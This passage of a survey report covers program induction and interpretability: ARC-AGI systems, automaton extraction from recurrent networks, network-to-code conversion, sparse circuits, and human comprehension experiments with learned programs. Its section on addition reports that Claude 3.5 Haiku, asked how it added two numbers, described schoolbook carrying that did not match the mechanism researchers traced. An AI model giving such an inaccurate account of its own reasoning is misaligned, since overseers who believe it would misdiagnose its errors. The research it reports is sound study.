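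In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains one small network shared by all the puzzles and a separate list of numbers for each puzzle. The network learns from the examples in both the training and test puzzles, but the test answers are hidden. The whole run took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The shared weights hold most of what the network learns, and anything specific to one puzzle has to fit into that puzzle's list.

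Latent program search uses such lists without retraining the network. In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, the weights stay fixed, and for each new puzzle the system looks for the list z that best accounts for the examples:

```
z* = the z that maximizes  Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | xⱼ, z)
```

It then uses z* to predict the output for the new input. A candidate z can be tested on the examples, much as a written program can, so the consistency check from the spreadsheet tasks can work for some latent programs too. Devlin and colleagues' induction model couldn't use the check because it had no separate object, such as z, that represented the rule and could be applied to every example. But z is still only a list of numbers, and a person can't look at it and find the equivalent of `GetFirst(Digit, 2)`.

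### Evolving programs in Python and English

Program writing also improved in 2025, mainly because large language models became better at it. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built a system in which a language model proposes many solutions to a puzzle, the system tests them on the examples, and the model revises them using the results. This continues until a solution gets every example right or the budget runs out. Pang's system writes Python and saves useful functions in a library for later puzzles. Berman's began with Python and then switched to English instructions.

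| System | Form of the solution | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, first version | Python | 53.6% | – |
| Berman, second version | English | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang | Python | 77.1% | 26.0% |

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives Berman's scores, and *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives Pang's. These scores don't establish that English works much better than Python, because Berman also changed the language model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok-4, and Pang's Python system did almost as well as Berman's English one. Pang's system was also cheaper, at about $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle compared with $8.42.

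English is easier for most people to read than Python, but it has no fixed rules for carrying out an instruction. For example, "move the small shape until it touches the large one" doesn't say whether shapes touch if only their corners meet. Python code has to specify this, and a reader can look it up. With English, a language model interprets the instruction in its activations each time, and its interpretation may differ from the reader's. Testing the instructions on the examples helps only with cases that the examples include.

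A system called SOAR trains its language model on its own failed programs. For example, a program that reflects a grid when it was supposed to rotate it is still a correct solution to a puzzle about reflection, so SOAR turns it into a new training example. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that SOAR solves 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a 2026 system that evolves short programs without a neural network and keeps the ones that compress the examples best. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with NVARC's solution, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, well above NVARC's 2025 score. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that programs and direct prediction solve different puzzles,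 although AlexNot and NVARC's solution also differ in almost every other way.

### The leading systems in December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation published its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that four teams passed the 85% grand prize threshold. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Small networks also improved a great deal, and one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

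At least one leading system writes programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. Another component then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids, so the program a person reads may not produce the final grid. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so the score isn't evidence that writing programs was the decisive choice. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation in general, and doesn't describe Chen's method.

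ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test in which a system has to play an unfamiliar game without being told the rules or the goal. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) presents a system that writes a model of the game in Python as it plays. It predicts what will happen before each set of moves, so every move tests the code. GPT-5.6-sol scored 85.1% on 25 public games with this setup. In a separate evaluation by ARC Prize, the same language model scored 13.3% on those games without the setup.

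That large difference can't all be attributed to the written model of the game, because the setup also included a memory and other tools. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra went from 70.3% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when an adapter let it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. Tufa Labs had the best score on the competition's private games, 72.56%.

Prior exposure to ARC may account for part of the scores on the older puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently learned about ARC in training, though nobody knows how much this helped. Comparisons between systems from different years are therefore much less informative than those by Devlin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who trained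 both kinds of model on the same data.

### Accuracy and understanding

All of these scores come from comparing outputs. Devlin and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet user needs correct strings, whether or not a program produced them. ARC scores depend only on the final grid. When a system generates 20,000 programs, code tests them, and nobody has to read even the one that supplies the answer.

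Chollet and colleagues suggest that a language model's written reasoning can count as a program in English. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro reached the solution with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Both would get the same credit, although a person could read the first in a minute and the second is as long as a book.

The human scores in these studies don't measure how well people can read the programs, because they come from people solving the puzzles themselves. Li and colleagues ran the programs that fit the examples on new grids and found that 9% were wrong. Those programs would have suited a test of reading. Showing people the code and asking them to predict its output on the new grids would have measured how well they understood it and whether they could have caught the errors before it was run.

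## Recovering a program from a trained network

In program induction, training leaves the procedure inside a network, but people can still try to get it out. They study the trained network and write down what it does, as a program, a circuit or an explanation in words. The results can look equally readable while differing greatly in how well they match the network:

| Grade of recovery | How it relates to the network |
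|---|---|
| Exact conversion | The program gives the same output as the network on every input |
| Faithful approximation | In tests, the program or circuit nearly always behaves like the network |
| Plausible description | The account would explain the outputs, but nobody has shown that the network works that way |

Graves and colleagues inferred pseudocode from their copying network. It was a plausible description, but it stopped matching the network's behavior on a sequence of 120 vectors.

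### Automata from recurrent networks

The oldest methods work on recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. If such a network needs to store only a few different things about the string, its hidden states should fall into a few groups. Each group can become one state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

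Suppose a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s. Extraction then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states. Ideally there are two groups, A for an even number of 1s so far and B for an odd number.
3. Take a hidden state from each group, feed the network a 0 or a 1, and see which group the new state belongs to.
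4. Note whether the network accepts or rejects in each group.
5. Compare the automaton with the network on new strings.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | accept |
| B | B | A | reject |

In 1992, Das, Giles and Sun trained a network with a soft stack, then rounded all the activations, which turned the soft stack into an ordinary one.

Grouping the hidden states is the hard part. One method from 1996 cuts the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. With 50 numbers and only two intervals for each, this allows 2⁵⁰ groups, or about 10¹⁵. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this method for 1,000 seconds per network and got incomplete automata, often with over 60,000 states. Clustering needs fewer groups, but someone has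 to choose the number beforehand, and choosing too few merges situations that the network treats differently.

Weiss and colleagues instead start with all hidden states in a single group and split it only when they have to. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question, whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that shows the error. The trained network can answer the first kind of question directly. For the second, the method compares the proposed automaton with the current grouping of hidden states.

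For example, a network that recognizes balanced brackets might have its hidden states after "(" and "((" in the same group, while the proposed automaton has separate states for them. Adding ")" to each gives "()", which the automaton accepts, and "(()", which it rejects. The method then runs the network on both strings. If the network classifies either string differently from the automaton, L* uses that string to correct the automaton. If their classifications match on both strings, the group was too broad and the method splits it.

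For each of seven small languages that researchers often use as tests, this method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. On random languages that need ten states, the extracted automata agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. Every disagreement the method reports between an automaton and its network is real, but it can stop finding disagreements while the two still differ, so the automaton may only approximate the network.

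Extraction also exposed faults in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction revealed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. People didn't have to suspect a particular fault before searching, as they did with the Neural GPU's long-carry errors, but they still had to know the intended rule to recognize "25.net" as a mistake. Extraction didn't yield a readable program for this network. It produced an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time.

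### Turning a recurrent network into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went further and produced Python code. Their system, MIPS, trains a network on input-output examples of one task and then converts it automatically. It is a synthesizer with an induction model inside, and it needs a new network for every task. It has four steps:

1. Find the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly.
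2. Rewrite the hidden state in simpler coordinates, so that many weights become zeros or other whole numbers, without changing what the network does.
3. Replace the hidden states with bits or whole numbers.
4. Look for the shortest formulas that produce the resulting tables.

In the third step, MIPS looks for regular spacing. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can replace these values with 1, 2, 4 and 5. In the network for binary addition, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed just four tight clusters, which is enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With clearer variable names, it is:

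```
carry = 0
for each pair of bits c, d, lowest first:
    output = carry XOR c XOR d
    carry  = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

The recovered program performs column addition, a method nobody had programmed into the network. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, which may still fail on numbers longer than those in its tests.

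The second step can make the difference between code that runs and code that people understand. These are the updates from two programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list, where x is the newest number:

```
without simplification               with simplification

next_a = −b + c + 190                next_a = x
next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480     next_b = a
next_c = b − e + 8                   next_c = b
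next_d = −b + e − x + 472            next_d = c
next_e = a + b − e − 187             next_e = d
output = 483 − next_d                output = the sum of all five
```

Given the right starting values, both programs are correct, but only the second makes it obvious that the program stores the five latest numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote Python after seeing example lists, solved 30 with three attempts at each. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had removed any task that their recurrent networks couldn't learn, which favours MIPS, and current language models are far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo. The results show more clearly that the two methods had different strengths in 2024 than that either was better.

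MIPS failed on tasks surprisingly similar to ones it solved. It recovered addition in base two but not in any base from three to seven, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. One common cause of failure is noise, which puts a few wrong numbers into the tables. A person might still recognize the formula, but MIPS requires it to fit every entry. Some networks also have no discrete states to find. For example, a network that reports whether 0 or 1 has been more common so far keeps track with a continuous value.

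Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, adapted the idea to transformers and to tasks with continuous values. Each component of their network either moves a number from one position to another or does a small calculation, usually on two numbers, which makes it easier to find a formula for each component. The system did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on.

### Transformers that convert exactly

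*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer much more tightly during training, so that it can be converted to Python without guesswork. Each piece of information has its own named variable, and each component follows a rule that fits in a table. For example, an attention head reads one variable at the current position, uses a table to find the matching value of another variable, and copies information from the nearest position with that value. Training starts with soft choices and gradually sharpens them. Discretization then fixes each choice, as in a Neural Random-Access Machine, and the tables become if statements.

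In a small demonstration, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. The learned program uses two attention heads:

```
head 1:  previous = the symbol one place back
head 2:  find the nearest position where previous = the current letter
         output the symbol there
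```

Friedman and colleagues' learned program for sorting up to eight symbols is over 99% accurate but hard to follow. It has about 300 lines, plus a table of learned weights that turns the variables into scores for each possible answer. One attention head checks for a 1 when the program is filling the first two places and for a 4 when it is filling the next four, then makes that number more likely. The program combines many such rules of thumb to produce the sorted list. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and that people might question whether they are easier to understand.

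The conversion is exact only for the network after discretization. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the design on nine tasks and found that this matters a great deal. Partway through training, one soft network got 90.5% of its sums completely right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2%. Lee and colleagues also found that scores for individual symbols had made some programs look much better than they were:

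| Task | Symbols correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking numbers by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Changes to the training data and the network later raised addition to 76.3% of whole answers.

The code helped Lee and colleagues explain errors. One program, which reports how often each number occurs in a list, made no mistakes on its test sample. But given seven 4s, it answered six. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because that answer had never appeared in the training data. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

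The frequency-ranking program was harder to explain. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. These are the scores for the second place:

| Contribution | Score for answering 3 | Score for answering 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program counts the 4s correctly, but the learned weights turn this count into a large penalty for the right answer. Lee and colleagues traced this mistake, but they did not recover the whole ranking procedure from the more than 2,000 lines of code. People can therefore have an exact program and be unable to say what it will do in general.

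Exactness and brevity also conflict when people try to convert ordinary transformers into programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, prove that a transformer has an exact equivalent in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, if its normalization steps can be replaced with linear ones. But the size of this program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove parts that have little effect and replace learned tables with simple operations such as "the same symbol". They call the result faithful if it matches the network's whole response on at least 90% of inputs.

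This often produced short, readable programs when the network was small and also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It did not work for networks that failed on longer inputs. Those networks may have no short program to recover, which would also explain why the automaton for the email network kept growing.

### How networks add

Addition is a good test of recovery because everyone knows the right answers and many people expect a network to use the method they learned at school. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add modulo 113, where the numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. They found that it treats numbers as angles:

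```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
score(c)      ≈ Σ cos(w(a + b − c))      over five values of w
```

Each w is a multiple of 2π/113, so going past 112 brings the angle back to the start. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because every cosine is then 1. With a single w, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Adding the scores for five values of w widens the gap.

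Removing any of these five frequencies made the network worse, but removing the others did not. This is good evidence that the formula is a faithful approximation. A reader who knows some trigonometry can see why the method works, although few programmers would choose it. But the explanation applies only to networks that people have checked. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later showed that other networks can learn a different procedure for the same task.

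Larger models are harder to study, and they can also produce explanations of their own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

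The model's answer is a correct explanation of how to add, but it does not match the mechanism the researchers found. Someone who believed the answer would look for mistakes in the carry, when the real cause might be a poor estimate of the sum's size.

Anthropic's account is also only an approximation. The researchers replaced parts of the model with more interpretable components, traced the connections between them on particular prompts, and tested their explanations by changing components and observing the effects. They got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

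### Sparse circuits

Another approach is to train language models whose connections are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it accurate on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

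One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works like this:

```
neuron 1:        is this an opening quotation mark?
neuron 2:        positive if it is double, negative if it is single
attention head:  find the mark, copy its type and predict the same type
```

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average. As they predicted, the full model often closed long nested lists with only one bracket. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list could also make it close the list with two. The dilution problem also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability.

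Here people read a recovered procedure and correctly predicted what the model would do on new inputs, which is how this report defined interpretability at the start. But each circuit covers one narrow task. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. A newer sparse model, in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), still has only five layers and was trained on simple stories.

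Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short Python functions to predict where in a text a given weight would matter. They tested each function on new text by switching the weight on only where the function predicted it would matter. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a function that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. A function that passes predicts where a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

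Researchers can also replace individual parts of an ordinary language model with code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes programs that imitate attention heads and can take their place without changing the model's behaviour much. Substituting the programs directly tests how faithful they are, because a bad imitation would disrupt the model. But the programs replace only attention heads, so much of the computation stays in the weights.

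Two of the largest teams in this field have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has shifted its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Lindsey's team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

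## When a program counts as interpretable

Friedman and colleagues' learned sorting program is ordinary Python, yet few people could say how its 300 lines put a list in order. Mohsenvand's arithmetic model is the other way round, since nobody can read its weights but a proof covers every sum it will ever do. People might call either of them interpretable, because the word covers at least four properties:

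| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Readable | The program is a text in a language with written rules, and a reader can find out from those rules what each symbol does |
| Traceable | Given the program and one input, a person can carry out every step by hand in a reasonable time and reach the program's output |
| Predictable | After studying the program, a person can give its output for new inputs, or do the task with its rule, without carrying out every step |
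| Provable | Someone can prove that the program meets a stated specification for every input in a stated set |

Whether a program is traceable or predictable depends on the person trying to understand it. A program can be proved correct only against a specification, so a provably correct program may still not do what its user wanted.

Zachary Lipton drew similar distinctions in a 2016 essay, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton calls a model simulatable, which is close to "traceable" here, if a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim describe three ways to test whether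 a model is interpretable. Researchers can watch experts use it in their real work, give ordinary people a simpler task such as predicting its output, or measure a proxy such as program length without involving people. The last test costs the least, but it is useful only if the proxy tracks what people understand.

A program can have any of the four properties and lack another. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis observe in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) that even a neural network is a program in a small language for adding layers and nodes. The Neural GPU's update rule fits on three lines, and anyone can look up what multiplication does. But adding two 20-bit numbers with it takes about 200 million multiplications, so nobody could trace the computation even though the text is readable.

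This program is easy to trace but hard to predict:

```
count = 0
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3n + 1
    count = count + 1
```

One short program counts the steps a number n takes to reach 1 when each step halves n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. The count is 10 for 26, 111 for 27 and 18 for 28. A computer can prove that the program's loop ends for every n from 1 to 1,000 by running each case, but that proof doesn't help a reader predict the count for 27.

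People can also predict the output of a program that they can't read or can't prove correct. Because of the proof, anyone who can add can predict the output of Mohsenvand's model without seeing its weights. The English instructions that Berman's system evolved for grid puzzles may lead most readers to the right grid, but they are too imprecise to support a proof.

### Four hard cases

Short programs can be surprisingly difficult to predict. This one is in the style of Parisotto and colleagues' string language:

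```
SubStr(v, (Digits, -2, Start), (Digits, -1, End))
```

It returns the text from the start of the second-last run of digits to the end of the last run. On some made-up part numbers it gives:

| Part number | Output |
|---|---|
| AB-120-X7 | 120-X7 |
| QT-9-M44 | 9-M44 |
| AB-120-X7-2026 | 7-2026 |
| AB-120-X | no output |

The third row shows that the code doesn't remove the letters at the front, though someone who looks at the first two rows and glances at the code could easily conclude that it does. Tracing the expression takes a few seconds per part number, but to predict where it will go wrong, a reader has to imagine part numbers with more or fewer runs of digits and know the language's conventions exactly, such as how it counts from the right.

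A circuit with redundant gates is a milder case. A full adder has three input bits, so a person can check a learned adder completely by trying all eight possible inputs, without working out what any gate is for. The circuit is provable and traceable, and anyone who has been told that it adds can predict its output, but the redundant gates make it hard to see why it works.

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, wrote sorting routines in assembly code that went into a widely used C++ library. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues describe it in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. The system searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few numbers correctly and quickly. One of its discoveries concerns a fragment that receives three numbers A, B and C after an earlier step has already made sure that B ≤ C:

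```
                 usual version          AlphaDev's version
smallest         min(A, B, C)           min(A, B)
middle           max(min(A, C), B)      max(min(A, C), B)
largest          max(A, C)              max(A, C)
```

The shorter version saves an instruction by leaving C out of the first line. This is correct because the earlier step ensures that C isn't smaller than B. Without that step, A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1 would give 2, 2, 3, omitting the 1.

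A programmer who reads only this fragment may well take it for a mistake, because the fact that makes it correct is elsewhere in the routine. The fragment is even harder to recognize in assembly code, where the minimum and maximum are spread over several comparisons and moves between registers. But the routine is easy to prove correct, because it only compares numbers and moves them around, so its behavior depends on their order and not on their size. Three numbers can come in 13 different orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541, so testing one case for each order proves the routine correct for every input.

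In the fourth case the difficulty is names. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2020, solves a set of tasks, looks for pieces of code that its solutions have in common and turns them into new functions. It then uses these functions to solve harder tasks. Its program for sorting a list amounts to this:

```
for n = 1 up to the length of the list:
    output concept_15(list, n)
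```

The program is short, and a reader who knows that concept_15 returns the nth item by size understands it at once. The name doesn't describe what the function does, so other readers have to look at its definition, which calls other learned functions, which may call still others. The program is much longer when written in the language's original operations.

LILO (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model to give each learned function a name and a short description. The language model could use the functions better once they were documented. This result doesn't show that the documentation helps people, though, and a name can mislead them if it describes only what the function usually does.

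### Experiments with logic programs

Researchers have tested whether names matter to people, although not with programs from neural synthesizers. The following experiments use logic programs of the kind learned by inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and uses no neural network.

The experiments stem from Donald Michie's 1988 proposal. In Michie's terms, a weak learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its result to people, who then do better than if they had studied only the same examples. Every program synthesizer meets the strong criterion because it produces a program. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation measurable.

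Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, modelled their test on the reading comprehension exercises that schoolchildren do. They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. A typical program is:

```
p(X, Y)   if  p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  mother(X, Y)
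```

If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p(John, Harry) is true, because p means "grandparent" and p1 means "parent".

In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the logic language Prolog worked through four such programs. The researchers wrote these themselves. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw only q1 and q2. Each program came with seven questions and a request to give p a meaningful name. These are the average scores out of seven:

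| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Students who named it wrongly | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 46 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 23 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 18 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 39 | 3.1 |

The few students who gave no name usually scored lowest. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would earn about 2.5 points. The students who misnamed the ancestor program did little better than that, even though it has at most four rules and they had been trained to read this language. Great-grandparent caused far less trouble, though it takes eight rules when written without p1. The ancestor program is recursive (p appears in its own definition), which seems to have mattered more than length. It also always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

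The students who could name a program may simply have been better at logic, so the table doesn't prove that a good name causes understanding. A pilot study gives some further support for that idea. About a third of its 16 computer science students made notes on their question sheets, and some of the notes show students naming the predicates before they answered, although nobody had told them to. Adding the helper p1 gave a marginal benefit only for great-grandparent, and only when the names were meaningless and the request for a name came after the questions.

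The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals, so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of families. An ILP system called Metagol learned the rule from examples. Participants who studied the examples couldn't work out the relation, but they could apply Metagol's rule correctly to new cases. Some relations are evidently hard for people to discover but easy to use once written down, and for these a learned program helps people with new cases in a way that a list of correct answers doesn't.

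### When a correct explanation does harm

A later experiment found that a learned rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used an ILP system to learn how to win at noughts and crosses. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, make a move that completes a line.
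- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair and that, once your opponent has replied and you have no pairs, lets you use the rule for winning in two.

Trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. The researchers therefore disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, with the same possible moves and wins. Players chose moves on 15 boards, trained on nine positions, then chose moves on 15 more. All of them saw the correct answers in training, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures. The researchers had made these explanations from the learned rules, so nobody had to read code.

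The main analysis covers 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, all with middling scores at the start. The group given explanations did better on positions that can be won in two moves (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference on wins in one move. On wins in three moves, that group did worse after seeing the explanation than before (p = 0.005), even though the rule was correct.

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to be small enough to learn, and it has to save effort when people use it. They measure size by the number of possible programs among which a learner would have to search:

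```
B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)·n)
```

Here n is the number of rules in the program, m the number of templates that a rule can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. For this game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. B is 1,024 for two rules and about a million for four. The full strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules, which makes B about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues estimated from what players wrote about their strategies that the online group could manage two rules and a group of students four. They expect people to learn only part of a program that exceeds the limit, and to play worse.

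The researchers measure the effort of applying a rule by adding up the symbols a person has to keep in mind. The rule for winning in one move only restates the aim of the game, so it saves no effort, and they expect no benefit from it. Counting pairs does save effort in winning in two moves, because the player no longer has to think through the opponent's replies.

The theory fits the results, but Ai and colleagues took the limits of two and four rules from the same experiment they used to test it. The student group was also too small to confirm anything, with only nine people in the main comparison. The finding of harm therefore comes from one game and 29 people.

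The written answers show another gap between the properties. In the online group that saw explanations, only two of the 37 answers about winning in two moves described the strategy well, compared with one of 33 in the group that didn't. Players were asked first about moves they had got wrong, so these figures probably understate what they knew. Still, the explanations improved people's play much more clearly than their ability to say what they were doing.

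People may understand a complicated program better if they learn it in pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood more when they met concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some participants rediscovered divide-and-conquer, which solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones, and participants performed better when the lessons included machine-learned explanations.

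### Programs as policies for agents

Neural synthesizers can write programs that control robots or game players, and researchers often claim explicitly that these programs are interpretable. Such a program is called a policy because it determines which action to take in each situation. The synthesizer receives only a reward, a number that shows how well the program did, and no input-output examples.

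Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, built a system of this kind, LEAPS, for the robot language Karel. They first trained a network on 35,000 random Karel programs to turn each program into a list of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour tend to have similar lists. LEAPS reuses this network for every task and runs a new search each time. It tries a batch of lists, decodes each into a program, runs the programs, and takes its next batch from around the lists that earned the highest rewards.

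LEAPS earned the full reward for climbing stairs and for escaping a maze. Its programs for these two tasks still earned it on grids enlarged to 100 by 100 cells, where neural policies trained directly on the tasks scored close to zero. On other tasks the programs were less robust. When the task was to collect a marker from every cell, the average reward fell from 0.45 on the original grid to zero on the large one.

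Trivedi and colleagues write that people can trust these programs more because they can simply read them. To support the claim of interpretability, they asked three people who could program, but who didn't know this language or these tasks, to improve three imperfect programs. Each person had half an hour per program, first changing up to five statements and then starting again with up to three. The average rewards were:

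| Task | LEAPS program | After up to 3 changes | After up to 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add markers where markers already are | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Put a marker in each of four corners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collect a marker from every cell | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Being able to edit the program is a real advantage, since nobody could improve a neural network by changing three of its weights by hand. But it is weak evidence that the participants understood the programs LEAPS generated. While editing, they saw an animation of the robot and the reward for their current version, so they could work by trial and error. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who wrote a program from scratch in the same half-hour.

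The program for the four corners makes the problem plain. It turns the robot right more than 20 times in a row, although every four right turns cancel out, and eventually puts down one marker. In the edited version that Trivedi and colleagues print, somebody has left nearly all of this spinning in place and added the following after it:

```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times: move
    putMarker
    turnRight
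```

A person wrote these few lines, which do the whole task. The improvement shows that the participant understood the task and the language, but it gives little evidence about whether the original program helped.

### Measuring interpretability with language models

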